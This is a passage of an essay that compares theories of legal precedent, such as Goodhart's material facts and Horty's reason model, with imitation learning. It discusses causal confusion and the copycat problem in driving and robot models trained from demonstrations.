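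Valvoda and colleagues measured each model's uncertainty about the outcomes in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The uncertainty was 2.99 nats with the new facts alone. Adding the earlier facts reduced it by 0.18 nats, or 6%, to 2.81, and adding the earlier arguments instead reduced it by 0.31, or 10%, to 2.68. (The paper's abstract gives 0.38 for the arguments, which does not match these figures.) They conclude that, in this court at least, a precedent's arguments matter more than its facts, and they treat this as evidence against Goodhart's view.

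I doubt that it counts against Goodhart. The facts section contains everything the court recorded about what happened to the applicant, most of which he would call immaterial. He would look for the material facts in the court's reasoning, because that is where judges show which facts they relied on. *ECtHR-PCR* (2024), a later study of the same court, supports this reading. It tested how well models could find the earlier cases relevant to a new one. The models did better with only the law section of the earlier cases than with the facts section or the whole judgment. The paper suggests that this is because judges discuss the important facts again in the law section, while the full account of the facts adds distractions.

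The effect is also small and uneven. For some articles, including those on the right to life and on freedom of assembly, the facts of the earlier cases helped more than the arguments, though there were too few cases per article to draw firm conclusions. The models could also process only the first few hundred words of each earlier case.

### What each side implies for a learner

An engineer who followed Goodhart would look for the features that the demonstrator believed the action depended on. Demonstrations alone include nothing like a judge's opinion, so under Goodhart's defaults she would ignore the date, the place and the people's identities, and treat almost everything else as material. A driving model built this way would copy the expert only in scenes that matched a recorded scene very closely. If every recorded stop happened to include a van in the next lane, the model would brake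 only when a van was there. To do better, she would have to find out what the action actually depended on, by asking the driver or by changing the features one at a time.

If Stone is right, even a thorough search of the recordings won't settle which rule they teach. Suppose someone teaches a household robot to tidy up by dropping a chipped mug into the bin. The object is a mug, a piece of crockery, a damaged thing, and a thing that could cut someone's hand. Two models can reproduce this demonstration perfectly, and then one throws away every mug in the house while the other throws away only broken things. The rule each model learns depends on which features it could already pick out and which rules it already favored among those that fit the recording. Engineers call these prior assumptions the model's inductive bias.

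Goodhart's defaults are prior assumptions of the same kind. A lawyer who treats the date of an accident as immaterial did not learn that from the case. Neither theory lets an engineer avoid making assumptions, but Goodhart wrote his down, so other people could dispute them. An engineer who lets the training procedure determine the assumptions may not discover them until the robot has thrown away mugs it should have kept.

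Lücke's version suggests a more cautious robot, which would act on its own only when the new situation was at least as strong a case for the same action, and would otherwise ask. A mug in sharp pieces belongs in the bin on all four descriptions, so the robot could act. An intact mug is a weaker case, so the robot should ask first. But the robot would already have to know that damage counts in favor of throwing something away, and it can't learn that from watching one mug go into the bin.

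## The view that a case ranks some reasons above others

Most real decisions involve reasons on both sides. A robot that knows damage is a reason to throw something away still has to decide what to do with a chipped mug that belonged to someone's grandmother. Grant Lamond holds that later courts learn from a precedent which reasons prevailed in one set of circumstances. He reached this view partly through a puzzle about distinguishing.

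If the trust case laid down a rule, a later court seems to rewrite that rule when it lets a recipient keep the property because she relied on the gift. Even a lower court can do this, and it is hard to see how a rule constrains judges who are free to rewrite it.

### The limits on rewriting a rule

Horty (2025) explains the puzzle with a household example. Jack and Jo have two children and have agreed to treat each other's decisions about them as precedents. Emma, who has just turned nine, asks Jo if she can stay up and watch TV. She has done her chores and homework but hasn't finished her dinner. Jo says yes because Emma is now nine. The household seems to have a new rule that children aged nine or older can stay up and watch TV.

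The next day Max, who is twelve, asks Jack the same thing. He has also done his chores and left his dinner, but he hasn't done his homework. Jack refuses because of the homework, and Max complains that the rule covers him. Max is right on the strict version of the rule view that Alexander and Sherwin defend. Most legal theorists would let Jack distinguish the two cases by adding "unless they have failed to do their homework" to Jo's rule.

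Joseph Raz, building on work by A. W. B. Simpson, argued that later courts can rewrite a rule only by adding restrictions that narrow it. The new version must also support the outcome of the case that introduced the rule and of any later case that relied on it.

Jack's exception for homework meets both conditions. If he had changed the rule to "girls can stay up and watch TV", it would have excluded Max but included a seven-year-old girl, whom Jo's rule didn't cover. If he had limited the rule to children who have finished their dinner, it would have been narrower but would no longer have supported letting Emma watch TV.

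So a rule can constrain judges who are able to change it. It's less clear why a judge like Jack, if he thinks he can improve Jo's rule, should be allowed to add an exception to it but not replace it with a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also says the rationale for such an oddly limited power is unclear. It adds that lawyers don't usually think a court changes the law when it distinguishes a case.

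The way lawyers cite cases also counts against the view that later courts rewrite the rules of earlier cases. Rigoni's dissertation on how judges reason from precedent, *Legal Rules, Legal Reasoning, and Nonmonotonic Logic* (2014), defends theories that do without strict rules and includes an example. In 1972 the US Supreme Court said in *Mosley* that the government has no power to restrict expression because of its content. Ten years later, in *Ferber*, it made an exception for child pornography. If *Ferber* had rewritten the rule in *Mosley*, a lawyer could cite *Mosley* for the exception, but any sensible lawyer would cite *Ferber*.

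### Following or distinguishing on the merits

Lamond (2005), in *Do Precedents Create Rules?*, argued that the basic requirement of precedent is that later courts treat an earlier case as correctly decided on its own facts. A rule would also settle in advance what to do when the facts are different, but on Lamond's view a precedent doesn't. The later court has to follow the precedent or distinguish it, and it chooses by assessing the new situation itself, without guessing what the first court would have said.

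Jo decided that Emma's age was a good enough reason to let her watch TV despite her unfinished dinner. Emma had done her homework, so Jo didn't have to weigh unfinished homework against anything. When Jack refuses Max, he is therefore deciding a question Jo never faced, rather than making an exception to her decision.

Lamond thinks the purpose of precedent is to make up for the loss of agreement among judges, by giving them fixed starting points without the power to legislate. On the rule view, its purpose is to settle the law so that people can plan around it. Lamond's account explains why judges pay so much attention to the facts of earlier cases, but it gives up some of the predictability that made the rule view attractive. A lawyer advising someone about a painting from a trust would have to ask about everything that might count on either side, instead of checking three facts.

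McBride (2018), in *No Reasons*, objects that Lamond misdescribes Raz's theory in important ways. Whether or not McBride is right, Horty has shown that Raz's conditions and a version of Lamond's idea lead to the same decisions.

### Horty's reason model

Horty made Lamond's idea precise by combining it with a method from earlier AI programs, which represented a legal case as a list of factors. A factor is a feature of a case that counts in favor of one side. In Horty's reason model, a decided case has three parts:

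- the facts, $X$, which are a set of factors, usually with some on each side
- the reason, $U$, which is the set of winning-side factors that the court gave as sufficient for its decision
- the outcome, meaning the side that won

Let $L$ be all the losing-side factors in $X$. The decision ranks a losing-side reason $V$ below a winning-side reason $W$ whenever

$$V \subseteq L \quad \text{and} \quad U \subseteq W.$$

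The symbol $\subseteq$ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The first condition holds because the court found $U$ sufficient despite all of $L$, so $U$ outweighs any factor or combination of factors in $L$. The second holds because Horty assumes that adding factors for the same side never weakens a reason.

A collection of decisions is inconsistent if it ranks $V$ below $W$ and also $W$ below $V$. A court that starts with a consistent collection may decide a new case for either side, on any reason, as long as adding its decision keeps the collection consistent.

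Suppose that in the household, being at least nine and having done one's chores both count in favor of TV, while an unfinished dinner and unfinished homework count against it. Emma is at least nine and has done her chores, but she hasn't finished her dinner. Jo let her watch TV because of her age. Jo's decision therefore ranks being at least nine, on its own or combined with having done one's chores, above an unfinished dinner.

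When Jack refuses Max over homework, he ranks age and chores, separately or together, below unfinished homework. Jo's decision didn't rank homework, so the two decisions are consistent. Under the model, Jack couldn't refuse Max over dinner alone, because that would rank being nine below an unfinished dinner, and Jo ranked them the other way round. He could give dinner and homework together as his reason, because Emma didn't have both against her. He could also have let Max watch TV, since Jo's decision left him free to choose.

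*Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) uses a result of Horty's that gives a quicker check. A collection is inconsistent exactly when it contains two cases with opposite outcomes and each case's stated reason was also present in the other. The reason based on Emma's age also applied to Max, and Emma hadn't finished her dinner either, so the unfinished dinner can't be the reason for refusing Max.

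Rigoni points out that precedent constrains a judge in the strict sense only when she would otherwise have decided differently. Under the reason model, precedent can constrain a judge in this way. Suppose Jack thinks that no child who leaves their dinner should watch TV. If Max had done his homework, precedent would still require Jack to let him watch.

### Why the two accounts allow the same decisions

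Horty proves that the reason model allows exactly the decisions that courts could reach by rewriting rules under Raz's two conditions. He sets out this equivalence in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) and in his later book.

Suppose one court decided for the plaintiff on reason $U$, and a later court wants to decide for the defendant on reason $R$, although $U$ is present again. The later court adds "unless $R$" to the first court's rule. This narrows the rule, so it meets Raz's first condition. It fails the second only if $R$ was already present in the first case, because the exception would then apply there and undo the original outcome. But if $R$ was present in the first case, the first court ranked $U$ above $R$, and the later court now ranks $R$ above $U$. The change therefore violates Raz's second condition exactly when it makes the ranking inconsistent.

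This gives Raz's conditions the justification they lacked. A court that follows them respects how earlier courts weighed the reasons, whether or not it thinks of itself as editing a rule.

It also means that nobody could tell from judges' decisions alone which of the two accounts they follow, so the argument has to be about which account explains the practice better. Horty prefers the ranking, partly because it separates distinguishing from overruling. A court that distinguishes a case keeps the old ranking and adds to it, while one that overrules it rejects the ranking. This also fits the way lawyers cite *Mosley* and *Ferber*.

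In Horty's account, many courts build the ranking together. Each adds a little when a case comes up, and the values of many judges gradually merge into a shared order of priorities. He regards this as a sensible way for a community to combine different people's values, though not as the only or best one.

However, the order of the cases can change the result. If Max had asked first and Jack had refused him only because he hadn't finished dinner, Jack would have ranked an unfinished dinner above age and chores. Jo would then have had to refuse Emma the next day, even though Jo thought Emma should be allowed to watch. An engineer who merged demonstrations from several drivers this way would have to decide whose demonstrations to treat as binding first.

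### Why a shorter reason binds more widely

Horty contrasts the reason model with what he used to call the result model and now calls the *a fortiori* model (Latin for "all the more so"). In the *a fortiori* model, the reason for a decision is all the factors that favored the winning side, rather than just the reason the court stated. A precedent settles a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for the same side, meaning that the new case has all the precedent's factors for that side and no new factors against that side. Lücke's version of Goodhart's theory is close to the *a fortiori* model.

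Suppose Max has done his homework but hasn't finished his dinner or done his chores, and that the undone chores only remove a reason in his favor. Under the reason model, Jo decided that being nine outweighs an unfinished dinner, so Jack must let Max watch TV. Under the result model, Jo decided only that being nine *and* having done one's chores outweighs an unfinished dinner. Max has only his age in his favor, so Jack can decide either way.

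Four factors give 16 possible situations. Under the reason model, Jo's decision settles the 4 in which a child is at least nine and has done their homework. Jack's original refusal of Max settles the 8 in which the homework is undone. The other 4, in which a child under nine has done their homework, remain open.

Under the result model, Jo's decision settles only 2 situations, because it applies only when the chores are also done. Jack's settles 4, because it applies only when the dinner is also unfinished. Together they leave 10 situations open. The same two decisions settle twice as many situations when the parents' stated reasons count, because each parent gave only one factor as the reason.

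The duress cases have the same structure. An intent to kill and a death can count as factors for withholding the defense, and the threat to the accused as a factor for allowing it. If the judges in *Howe* withheld the defense because of the intent, then *Howe* also settles a case of attempted murder. If they withheld it because of the intent and the death together, it doesn't, just as Jo's decision wouldn't settle Max's case if her reason had included chores. Lord Jauncey's view in *Gotts*, that no earlier case had settled the question, fits the second reading.

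### Dicta, alternative grounds and tests with several parts

The result model makes it hard to distinguish ratio from dicta. As Rigoni argues, if every factor on both sides belongs to the precedent, hardly anything is left to be dictum. In the reason model, the ratio is the rule that leads from the stated reason to the outcome, and the other factors for the winning side are inessential. If Jo had added that she was pleased about the chores, her remark might influence Jack but wouldn't bind him.

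Horty's model gives each case only one reason. Rigoni extends it by letting a case have several independent stated reasons, each ranked above everything on the losing side. In *Newport Yacht Basin* (2012), an American trial judge had awarded legal fees on three grounds, each sufficient on its own. The appeal court rejected each ground separately, whereas if the three had formed a single reason, rejecting one would have been enough to remove it. Rigoni's extension also avoids the problem with Wambaugh's test, under which neither of two sufficient grounds counts as binding.

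Rigoni has more difficulty with cases in which a court sets out a test with several parts. In *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered state laws that gave money to religious schools. It said that such a law is unconstitutional if it has no secular purpose, if its main effect is to advance or inhibit religion, or if it entangles the government too much with religion. The court found that the laws had a secular purpose, didn't decide what their main effect was, and struck them down because of the entanglement.

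Entanglement was the only reason that outweighed any others in *Lemon*, so under the reason model the other two parts of the test are dicta. But American lawyers took the whole test seriously as law. Rigoni solves this by letting a case rank reasons that were absent from its facts and giving them the same weight as the reason that decided it.

He admits that this blurs the line between ratio and dicta. It also raises the question of why Lord Griffiths's remark about attempted murder didn't bind, since Griffiths too said what the law would be on facts that weren't before him. One could answer that the court in *Lemon* adopted its test as a whole, while Lord Griffiths spoke for himself. That seems right, but it depends on what the judges meant to commit themselves to, which the ranking leaves out.

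### Precedents that contradict each other

Horty's basic definition assumes that the existing decisions are consistent, which is unrealistic for a large body of case law. If they already conflict, any new decision leaves them in conflict, so the definition would forbid every decision. Canavotto develops Horty's suggestion that a court should only have to avoid adding new inconsistencies. She proves that under this rule a court always has a permitted decision and is never required to decide for both sides.

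Her examples concern people who move abroad and want to pay income tax there. Mr. A had a permanent job in the new country but had spent only a month there, and he lost because of the short stay. Mrs. B had a permanent job and had spent only a month there too, and she had also opened a bank account. She won because of the job. These decisions conflict because the reason for each decision was also present in the other case.

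Mr. C has a permanent job abroad, has spent only a month there, and owns a house in his home country. Canavotto shows that he has to lose, even though the two precedents conflict. The court in Mr. A's case decided that a permanent job isn't enough to overcome such a short stay. The court in Mrs. B's case decided the opposite, but she had no house at home. A decision for Mr. C would rank a permanent job above a short stay and a house at home together. No court has done that, and it would contradict Mr. A's case in a new way.

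The check is also practical. Ten factors on each side can form more than a million pairs of opposing reasons, but with 100 earlier decisions for each side, Canavotto's method needs at most 300 comparisons.

Sometimes conflicting precedents support both outcomes. Canavotto then suggests preferring a decision that contradicts fewer precedents than its rival and is supported by at least as many. This is reasonable if all the precedents have equal authority, but one Supreme Court decision should count for more than several from the High Court. An engineer with a hundred recordings of careless drivers and five of careful ones would have a similar problem if each recording counted equally.

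### Reading a classifier's training data as precedents

A classifier is a model that sorts each input into a category, such as "brake" or "don't brake". Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) prove in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* that classifiers are closely related to Horty's model. Their classifiers assign "plaintiff", "defendant" or "undetermined" to every possible set of factors. They also require that adding factors in favor of the winning side, or removing factors against it, never changes the decision.

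A collection of precedents is consistent exactly when some classifier of this type fits all of them. In the result model, a classifier fits a precedent if it gives the right outcome for the full facts. In the reason model, Liu and colleagues first delete every winning-side factor that the court left out of its reason, and the classifier has to give the same outcome for what remains. In Emma's case, the classifier would have to allow TV for a child who is nine and hasn't finished dinner, with no mention of chores.

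In this setting, a stated reason lets an example count as a harder case that nobody has seen, one with fewer reasons for the same action. Suppose a driver brakes at a red light with a pedestrian in the road and a van stopped in the next lane, although a truck is close behind. The engineer has listed the light, the pedestrian and the van as possible reasons to brake, and the truck as a reason not to. Without the driver's reason, this recording requires braking only when all three reasons to brake are present. If the driver says she braked for the light, it requires braking at any red light unless there is a reason not to other than the truck. The engineer can then drop the van from the conditions for braking without finding a recording that doesn't include one.

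Ordinary training data has outcomes but no stated reasons, so it is closer to the result model. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2026) treat such data as a body of case law to analyze how opaque machine-learning systems use it, or how they should. They wrote software that carries out the theory's calculations, tried it on a series of datasets, and found that the theory describes some types of data better than others. It would fit poorly, for example, if people with nearly identical records often got opposite outcomes, because the precedents would keep contradicting each other.

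### Who chooses the factors

All of this depends on an existing list of factors. Horty acknowledges that his model starts after a person with legal expertise has described each case in terms of factors. The model works out what follows from that description but provides no way to check whether the description was good.

How undone chores count can decide the case. Under the reason model, Jack had to let Max watch TV when Max had done his homework but not his chores, because the undone chores only removed a reason in Max's favor. If undone chores also count *against* TV, as undone homework does, Jack has a new reason to refuse, which he may act on under both models. Neither parent said which way chores should count.

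The freedom to add factors could also make a precedent almost useless. If Jack could count the color of Max's shirt as a reason against TV, he could distinguish Emma's case whenever he liked, unless she had worn the same color. Lamond would answer that Jack has to judge honestly whether the color matters. Judges surely should do that, but the requirement comes from the merits of the case, and the formal model doesn't enforce it.

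Precedents can supply part of the list. Rigoni separates simple reasons, which a judge can readily see in the facts, from complex ones, which need an argument. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the US Supreme Court allowed a police officer to search someone for weapons if the officer reasonably believed the person was armed and dangerous. In *Pennsylvania v. Mimms* (1977), it held that a bulge in a man's jacket was enough for an officer to conclude that he was armed. Later courts can rely on *Mimms* to establish the factor and on *Terry* for what follows from it. Somebody still has to notice the bulge and see that it counts toward the man being armed, and Rigoni leaves that step outside his theory.

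Stone's objection about levels of generality applies here too. Jo said that Emma could stay up because she was nine, but the factor might be "is at least nine", "is old enough to get up for school without help" or "has just had a birthday". Max is twelve and may satisfy only the first. Jo's decision ranks the factor she had in mind above an unfinished dinner, but it doesn't show which factor that was.

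Many features also come in degrees. Max might have left one spoonful of his dinner or all of it, and a simple list of features doesn't distinguish the two. In the last chapter of his book, Horty extends his model to such features and finds that he must also refine the ranking of reasons.

The engineer has a harder job than the lawyer, because lawyers usually agree about which side a factor favors. A wet road is a reason to start braking early and also a reason not to brake hard, so the engineer has to decide which kind of braking she means before she can list the wet road as a reason for or against it. Her recordings of the road and the driver's foot also don't include a list of reasons.

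## Whether demonstrations show which features mattered

An engineer without a list of reasons may fail to find them in the recordings, even if she collects many. De Haan and colleagues gave a simple example of this in 2019.

Two models learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A gets a picture of the windshield and dashboard, and model B gets the same picture with the dashboard covered. A dashboard light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both models predict the driver's actions well on the recordings, but only model B drives well on the road. Model A has learned to brake when the light is on, so it treats an effect of braking as the cause. Driving worse with more information is the usual symptom of causal confusion.

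### Eight candidate sets

For example, suppose the driver brakes only for pedestrians. The engineer records four scenes, noting whether there is a pedestrian ahead, whether the brake light is on and whether the road is wet. In two scenes there is a pedestrian, the light is on and the driver brakes. In the other two there is no pedestrian, the light is off and the driver keeps going. One scene in each pair has a wet road.

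The driver might have acted on any of $2^3 = 8$ sets of features. A set fits the recordings if some rule using only those features gives the driver's action in all four scenes. The last column of the table shows what such a rule does in a fifth scene, where a pedestrian has just stepped onto a dry road and nobody has braked yet.

| Features used | Fits all four scenes? | Action in the fifth scene |
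|---|---|---|
| none | no | – |
| wet road | no | – |
| pedestrian | yes | brakes |
| pedestrian, wet road | yes | brakes |
| brake light | yes | drives on |
| brake light, wet road | yes | drives on |
| pedestrian, brake light | yes | could be either |
| all three | yes | could be either |

Six of the eight feature sets fit the recordings perfectly, and a thousand more scenes of the same four kinds would not rule out any of them. Choosing the smallest set that fits doesn't help, since the pedestrian alone and the light alone fit equally well. In the fifth scene, which has a pedestrian with the light off, two of the six sets make the car stop and two make it drive on. The two sets that contain both features allow either action, because the recordings never include such a scene.

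Covering the dashboard removes the four fitting sets that include the light. Both remaining sets make the car stop, so model B does better with less information.

Real recordings usually contain a few scenes like the fifth. The light comes on just after the driver presses the pedal, so each stop begins with a moment with a pedestrian and no light. Suppose the camera takes twelve pictures a second and the driver stops once a minute, for five seconds. The light is still off in the first picture of the stop and still on in the first picture after it. A rule that copies the light is wrong in those 2 pictures and right in the other 718 from that minute, or 99.7% of the time.

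### What changes when the model drives

On the road, a car that followed this rule would never stop for anyone. It starts with the light off, so the model doesn't brake, and the light stays off. If something did turn the light on, the model would brake, which would keep the light on, and the car would stop and stay stopped.

In the recordings, the light depends on what the driver did a moment earlier. She braked because of a pedestrian, who was usually still there in the next picture. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things go together, in this case the braking and the light. Once the model is driving, the light depends on what the model did a moment earlier, so it no longer has anything to do with pedestrians. A model that relies on the pedestrian doesn't have this problem,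 because a pedestrian is a reason to brake whoever is driving.

Many prediction tasks don't have this loop. A model that labels photographs has no effect on the next photograph, so an accidental clue that worked in training will often keep working. A driver's actions, by contrast, affect much of what she sees next, including her speed, lane position and distance to the car in front, and any of these can mislead a model trained on her driving in the same way as the brake light.

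Standard statistical methods for inferring causes from recorded data may not show which features mattered. De Haan and colleagues tried the idea behind one of them on MountainCar, a simple game in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The input contained two real causes of the expert's action and one nuisance feature, the expert's previous action. They measured how much information each feature gives about the next action. The two causes scored 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the nuisance feature scored 0.654, more than one of the real causes.

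The method then measures how much each feature still reveals about the expert's action once everything about the previous moment is known. A real cause should add something, but the previous moment in this game determines the car's next position and speed exactly, so these causes had almost nothing left to add. Their scores fell to 0.013 and 0.019, and the nuisance feature's fell to 0.027. By the usual reading, none of the three caused the expert's action. De Haan and colleagues argue that such predictable changes are common in imitation learning, and that someone therefore has to intervene to find the causes.

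### The 2019 experiments

De Haan and colleagues tested whether causal confusion does real damage by adding a nuisance feature to five standard tasks: MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs that had already learned the tasks by trial and error. In one version of each task, the learner's input included the expert's previous action, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a symbol in the corner of the screen in the Atari games. The other version replaced the number with random noise or left out the symbol. Both versions used the same demonstrations and network design.

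All the models predicted held-out actions almost perfectly. With more demonstrations, the models that did not receive the previous action as input approached the expert's performance. The models that did receive it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the model that received the previous action had lower prediction error on held-out demonstrations than the model that didn't, but earned less reward when it played.

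These tests don't measure how often the problem arises when researchers don't introduce it deliberately. For that, de Haan and colleagues used driving results from Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*. That team collected 2.5 million pictures from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the expert driver. Their models received the view from the front of the car and an overhead plan of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In some versions, the plan also included the car's recent path.

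The team first measured perplexity on held-out recordings. Perplexity is lower when a model gives more probability to what the expert did. They then let the models drive at eight new locations, ten times each. If a car got stuck, the game's own driver took over, and this counted as an intervention.

| Overhead plan | Own path included? | Perplexity | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
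|---|---|---|---|---|
| turns with the car | no | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| turns with the car | yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| north at the top | no | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
| north at the top | yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |

(True perplexity is never below 1, so these figures are presumably its logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, the first two rows mean that the models typically gave the expert's action a probability of about 37% without the path and 43% with it.)

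With the path included, the models predicted the expert better but had about twice as many collisions or more. The collision counts varied a lot from run to run, but better prediction came with more collisions for both kinds of plan. Extra input alone doesn't seem to explain this, because adding a road map instead of the path harmed the driving less and didn't improve the predictions. The team had also randomly disturbed the expert's steering so that the recordings would include recoveries from mistakes.

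Wang and colleagues blamed behavioral cloning for fitting the expert's data too closely. De Haan and colleagues more specifically diagnosed causal confusion, since a car's recent path reveals its recent actions. That diagnosis seems plausible, but they inferred it from the symptom. Changing the path by hand while the model drove would have tested it more directly.

### Copying the last action

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied what they called the copycat problem, in which a model learns to repeat the expert's previous action. In their example, a driver waiting at a red light brakes at every moment until the light turns green, then accelerates at every moment. A model that always repeats the previous action is wrong only once, when the light changes, but if it drives the car itself, it never sets off.

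They expected the problem when the expert's actions change slowly and the model can work out the last action from its input. Two consecutive pictures are often enough to work out that action, because the difference between them shows how the car is moving.

Wen and colleagues tested this with six simulated robots. They trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it, and compared its error on the expert's actions with its error on the imitator's. If the imitator is copying its own earlier actions, they should be easier to predict. The imitator's actions were easier to predict for all six robots, and for Hopper the error was about an eighth of the expert's. The robots whose actions were easiest to predict also tended to earn the least reward compared with their experts. One two-legged robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and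 some copies of another robot never started moving.

Wen and colleagues then trained a model to discard whatever its input revealed about the previous action, except what also helped predict the next one. On Hopper, this model's error on held-out demonstrations was more than ten times the ordinary model's, so choosing by prediction error would have favored the ordinary model. But the new model earned 683 points of reward, compared with 293 for the ordinary model and 1,780 for the expert.

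Past observations could also help. These robots could sense the positions of their joints but not the speeds, which they had to infer from earlier positions. Ordinary cloning did better with the extra observation on five of the six robots. Removing past observations would have removed a misleading trace of the expert's actions, but also a real reason for them.

### Robots since 2025

Many recent robot learning models predict a whole sequence of actions at once, which makes repeating the previous action less useful. Some still fail when their surroundings change slightly.

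In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated ALOHA, a two-armed robot whose right arm had to pick up a red cube and pass it to the left arm. The red cube started in a different place each time, but six other cubes, irrelevant to the task, always had the same colors and positions. The researchers trained ACT, a widely used type of model, on these scenes, then removed the six cubes and tested it again. Each result is an average over three trained models with 50 attempts each.

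ACT completed the transfer in 89% of attempts with the extra cubes present, but in only 23% without them. Without the extra cubes, it still touched the red cube in 87% of attempts, so the arm usually reached roughly the right place, but it lifted the cube in only 54%.

Their remedy, Causal-ACT, adapts the 2019 method to ACT. The network turns each camera picture into 153,600 numbers, and a mask switches some of them off. The masks are random during training. Afterwards, the robot tries the task with different masks, and a simple formula uses the rewards to estimate which numbers to keep. With the chosen mask, the robot completed 96% of transfers with the extra cubes present and 82% without them. (The paper's text gives 88% for the second figure, but its table lists 88% as the success rate for touching the cube.) With a random mask, the robot completed only 48% without the extra cubes, so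 the search for a good mask accounts for much of the improvement. That search required letting the robot attempt the task and scoring the results, which goes beyond learning from demonstrations.

Chen and colleagues describe ACT's failure as causal confusion, but their experiment leaves this uncertain. The brake light misled model A because it went on and off with the braking. The six cubes were the same in every demonstration, so they couldn't have helped ACT predict which action the expert would take. ACT may have used them as landmarks for locating the red cube, or it may have handled an unfamiliar kind of image badly. The demonstrations couldn't have taught ACT that the cubes were irrelevant, just as a line of cases that all arose in London can't show whether London matters.

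*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a test closer to the brake light example. A real robot had to take a book from a shelf by pulling it horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book was lying on top. In the demonstrations, a white background tended to go with the horizontal pull. When the background was white, the trained robot often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, causing the top book to fall. It succeeded in 44% of attempts. After the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data, it succeeded in 84%.

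Another method compared failed attempts with successful ones to find the cause of failure. It appears to have identified the stacked book as the cause instead of the white background. The robot failed when there was a book on top, so the book was correlated with failure, just as a brake light is correlated with braking.

Memory also still causes problems. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested real robots on four tasks that require it, such as searching drawers for a key without opening the same one twice. Robots that received only the current picture succeeded in 14.4% of attempts on average, and those that also received earlier pictures succeeded in 12.8%. The earlier pictures improved results on two tasks and worsened them on the other two. When the task was to put two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl, the robot with earlier pictures sometimes made the dropping motion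 with an empty gripper.

They also ran a simulated test in which a robot entered a seven-digit password on buttons that changed places each time. The correct next button depended on how many the robot had already pressed, so the researchers trained one version to report that number as well. It became better at this on held-out demonstrations but much worse during its own attempts, where its accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and its success at entering the password fell from 56% to 19%. The mismatch seen in Pong can therefore appear even when the engineer knows which fact matters and trains the model to track it.

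Sobol Mark and colleagues blame a lack of varied histories in the training data. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and skilled operators produce only a small fraction of them. A robot that fumbles will soon have a history unlike any it was trained on. Their method keeps only a few important moments, such as the opening of a drawer, and it raised average success on the four real tasks to 53.6%.

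A robot that does worse when given history isn't necessarily copying its previous actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, applied a test like that of Wen and colleagues to diffusion policies, a newer type of model that refines random noise into a sequence of actions. Older models still depended too heavily on the previous action, but the diffusion policies depended on it less than the expert did. Even so, the diffusion policies did worse when they received history.

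### Evidence that more data helps

Some recent robots use history without performing worse. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, added memory to a large model that already controlled several kinds of robot. With memory, the model matched the version without it on difficult handling tasks, even though it had no special protection against causal confusion. They largely credit their training data, which included demonstrations of varying quality and speed as well as internet videos. This is plausible, because when people do the same job at different speeds, each action is a less reliable guide to the next. But they didn't test this explanation by removing the variety from the data.

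Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, measured how the number of demonstrations affected performance. A simulated robot learned to attach a leg to a table from a scripted expert that sometimes paused or repeated a movement, as people do. A robot that receives only the last two pictures can't tell how long it has been waiting. With 200 demonstrations, long-history models still did poorly if they checked the scene after every few movements. With 1,000, the best of them succeeded in 93.2% of attempts, compared with 90.6% for the best short-history model. In the marshmallow team's study, a model using ordinary history also caught up with the team's own method on one task once there were enough demonstrations.

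So causal confusion isn't inevitable, and more data can reduce it. But the number of demonstrations is a poor guide to whether there are enough. A thousand copies of the four driving scenes would leave the same six candidates, while one clear recording of the fifth would rule out the brake light as the sole cause. The data in *MEM* was varied as well as plentiful, and the extra demonstrations in the table-leg task included more of the expert's pauses and repetitions, so neither result separates the effect of quantity from that of variety.

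### What held-out accuracy can prove

A learner that predicts held-out examples well has found something that correlated with the demonstrator's actions in the situations she happened to face. That may be her reason for acting, but good prediction doesn't prove it. Models A and B both predict the driver's actions well, and B is right about why she brakes, but their scores don't distinguish them.

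Lawyers had the same difficulty with duress before *Gotts*. Every deliberate murder involved both an intent to kill and a death, so lawyers could not tell from those cases which of the two ruled out the defence. A court has to wait for a case that separates such features, but an engineer can cover the brake light, or switch it on by hand, and see what the model does.

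## Finding the reason by changing one feature or asking the demonstrator

Judges can make up a case that separates two features instead of waiting for one to arise. In *California v. Carney* (1985), police suspected a man of trading drugs for sex in a motor home parked in downtown San Diego, and searched it without a warrant. American police can often search a car without a warrant but usually need one for a home, and the motor home was both. *A Process Model of Legal Argument with Hypotheticals*, by Ashley, Lynch and colleagues, uses the oral argument in the US Supreme Court to show how judges test a proposed rule.

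The state's lawyer proposed that police need no warrant to search anything that has wheels and moves under its own power. A justice asked about a motor home that still has its wheels but has spent three months in a mobile home park, hooked up to water and electricity. The lawyer kept his rule, arguing that police can't tell how long a vehicle has been there. Carney's lawyer proposed that police need a warrant to search any place with the signs of a home. When asked about a big Cadillac with a bed inside and its curtains drawn, he limited his rule to signs that an officer could observe objectively. When asked about a van going down the road, he added an exception for vehicles that could drive away at any moment.

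According to Ashley and colleagues, a lawyer can answer such a question by defending the rule, changing it, or replacing it. Law teachers give students the same exercise. In *The Supreme Court's Use of Hypothetical Questions at Oral Argument*, Prettyman warned advocates to prepare for a stream of these questions, some about situations unrelated to their case.

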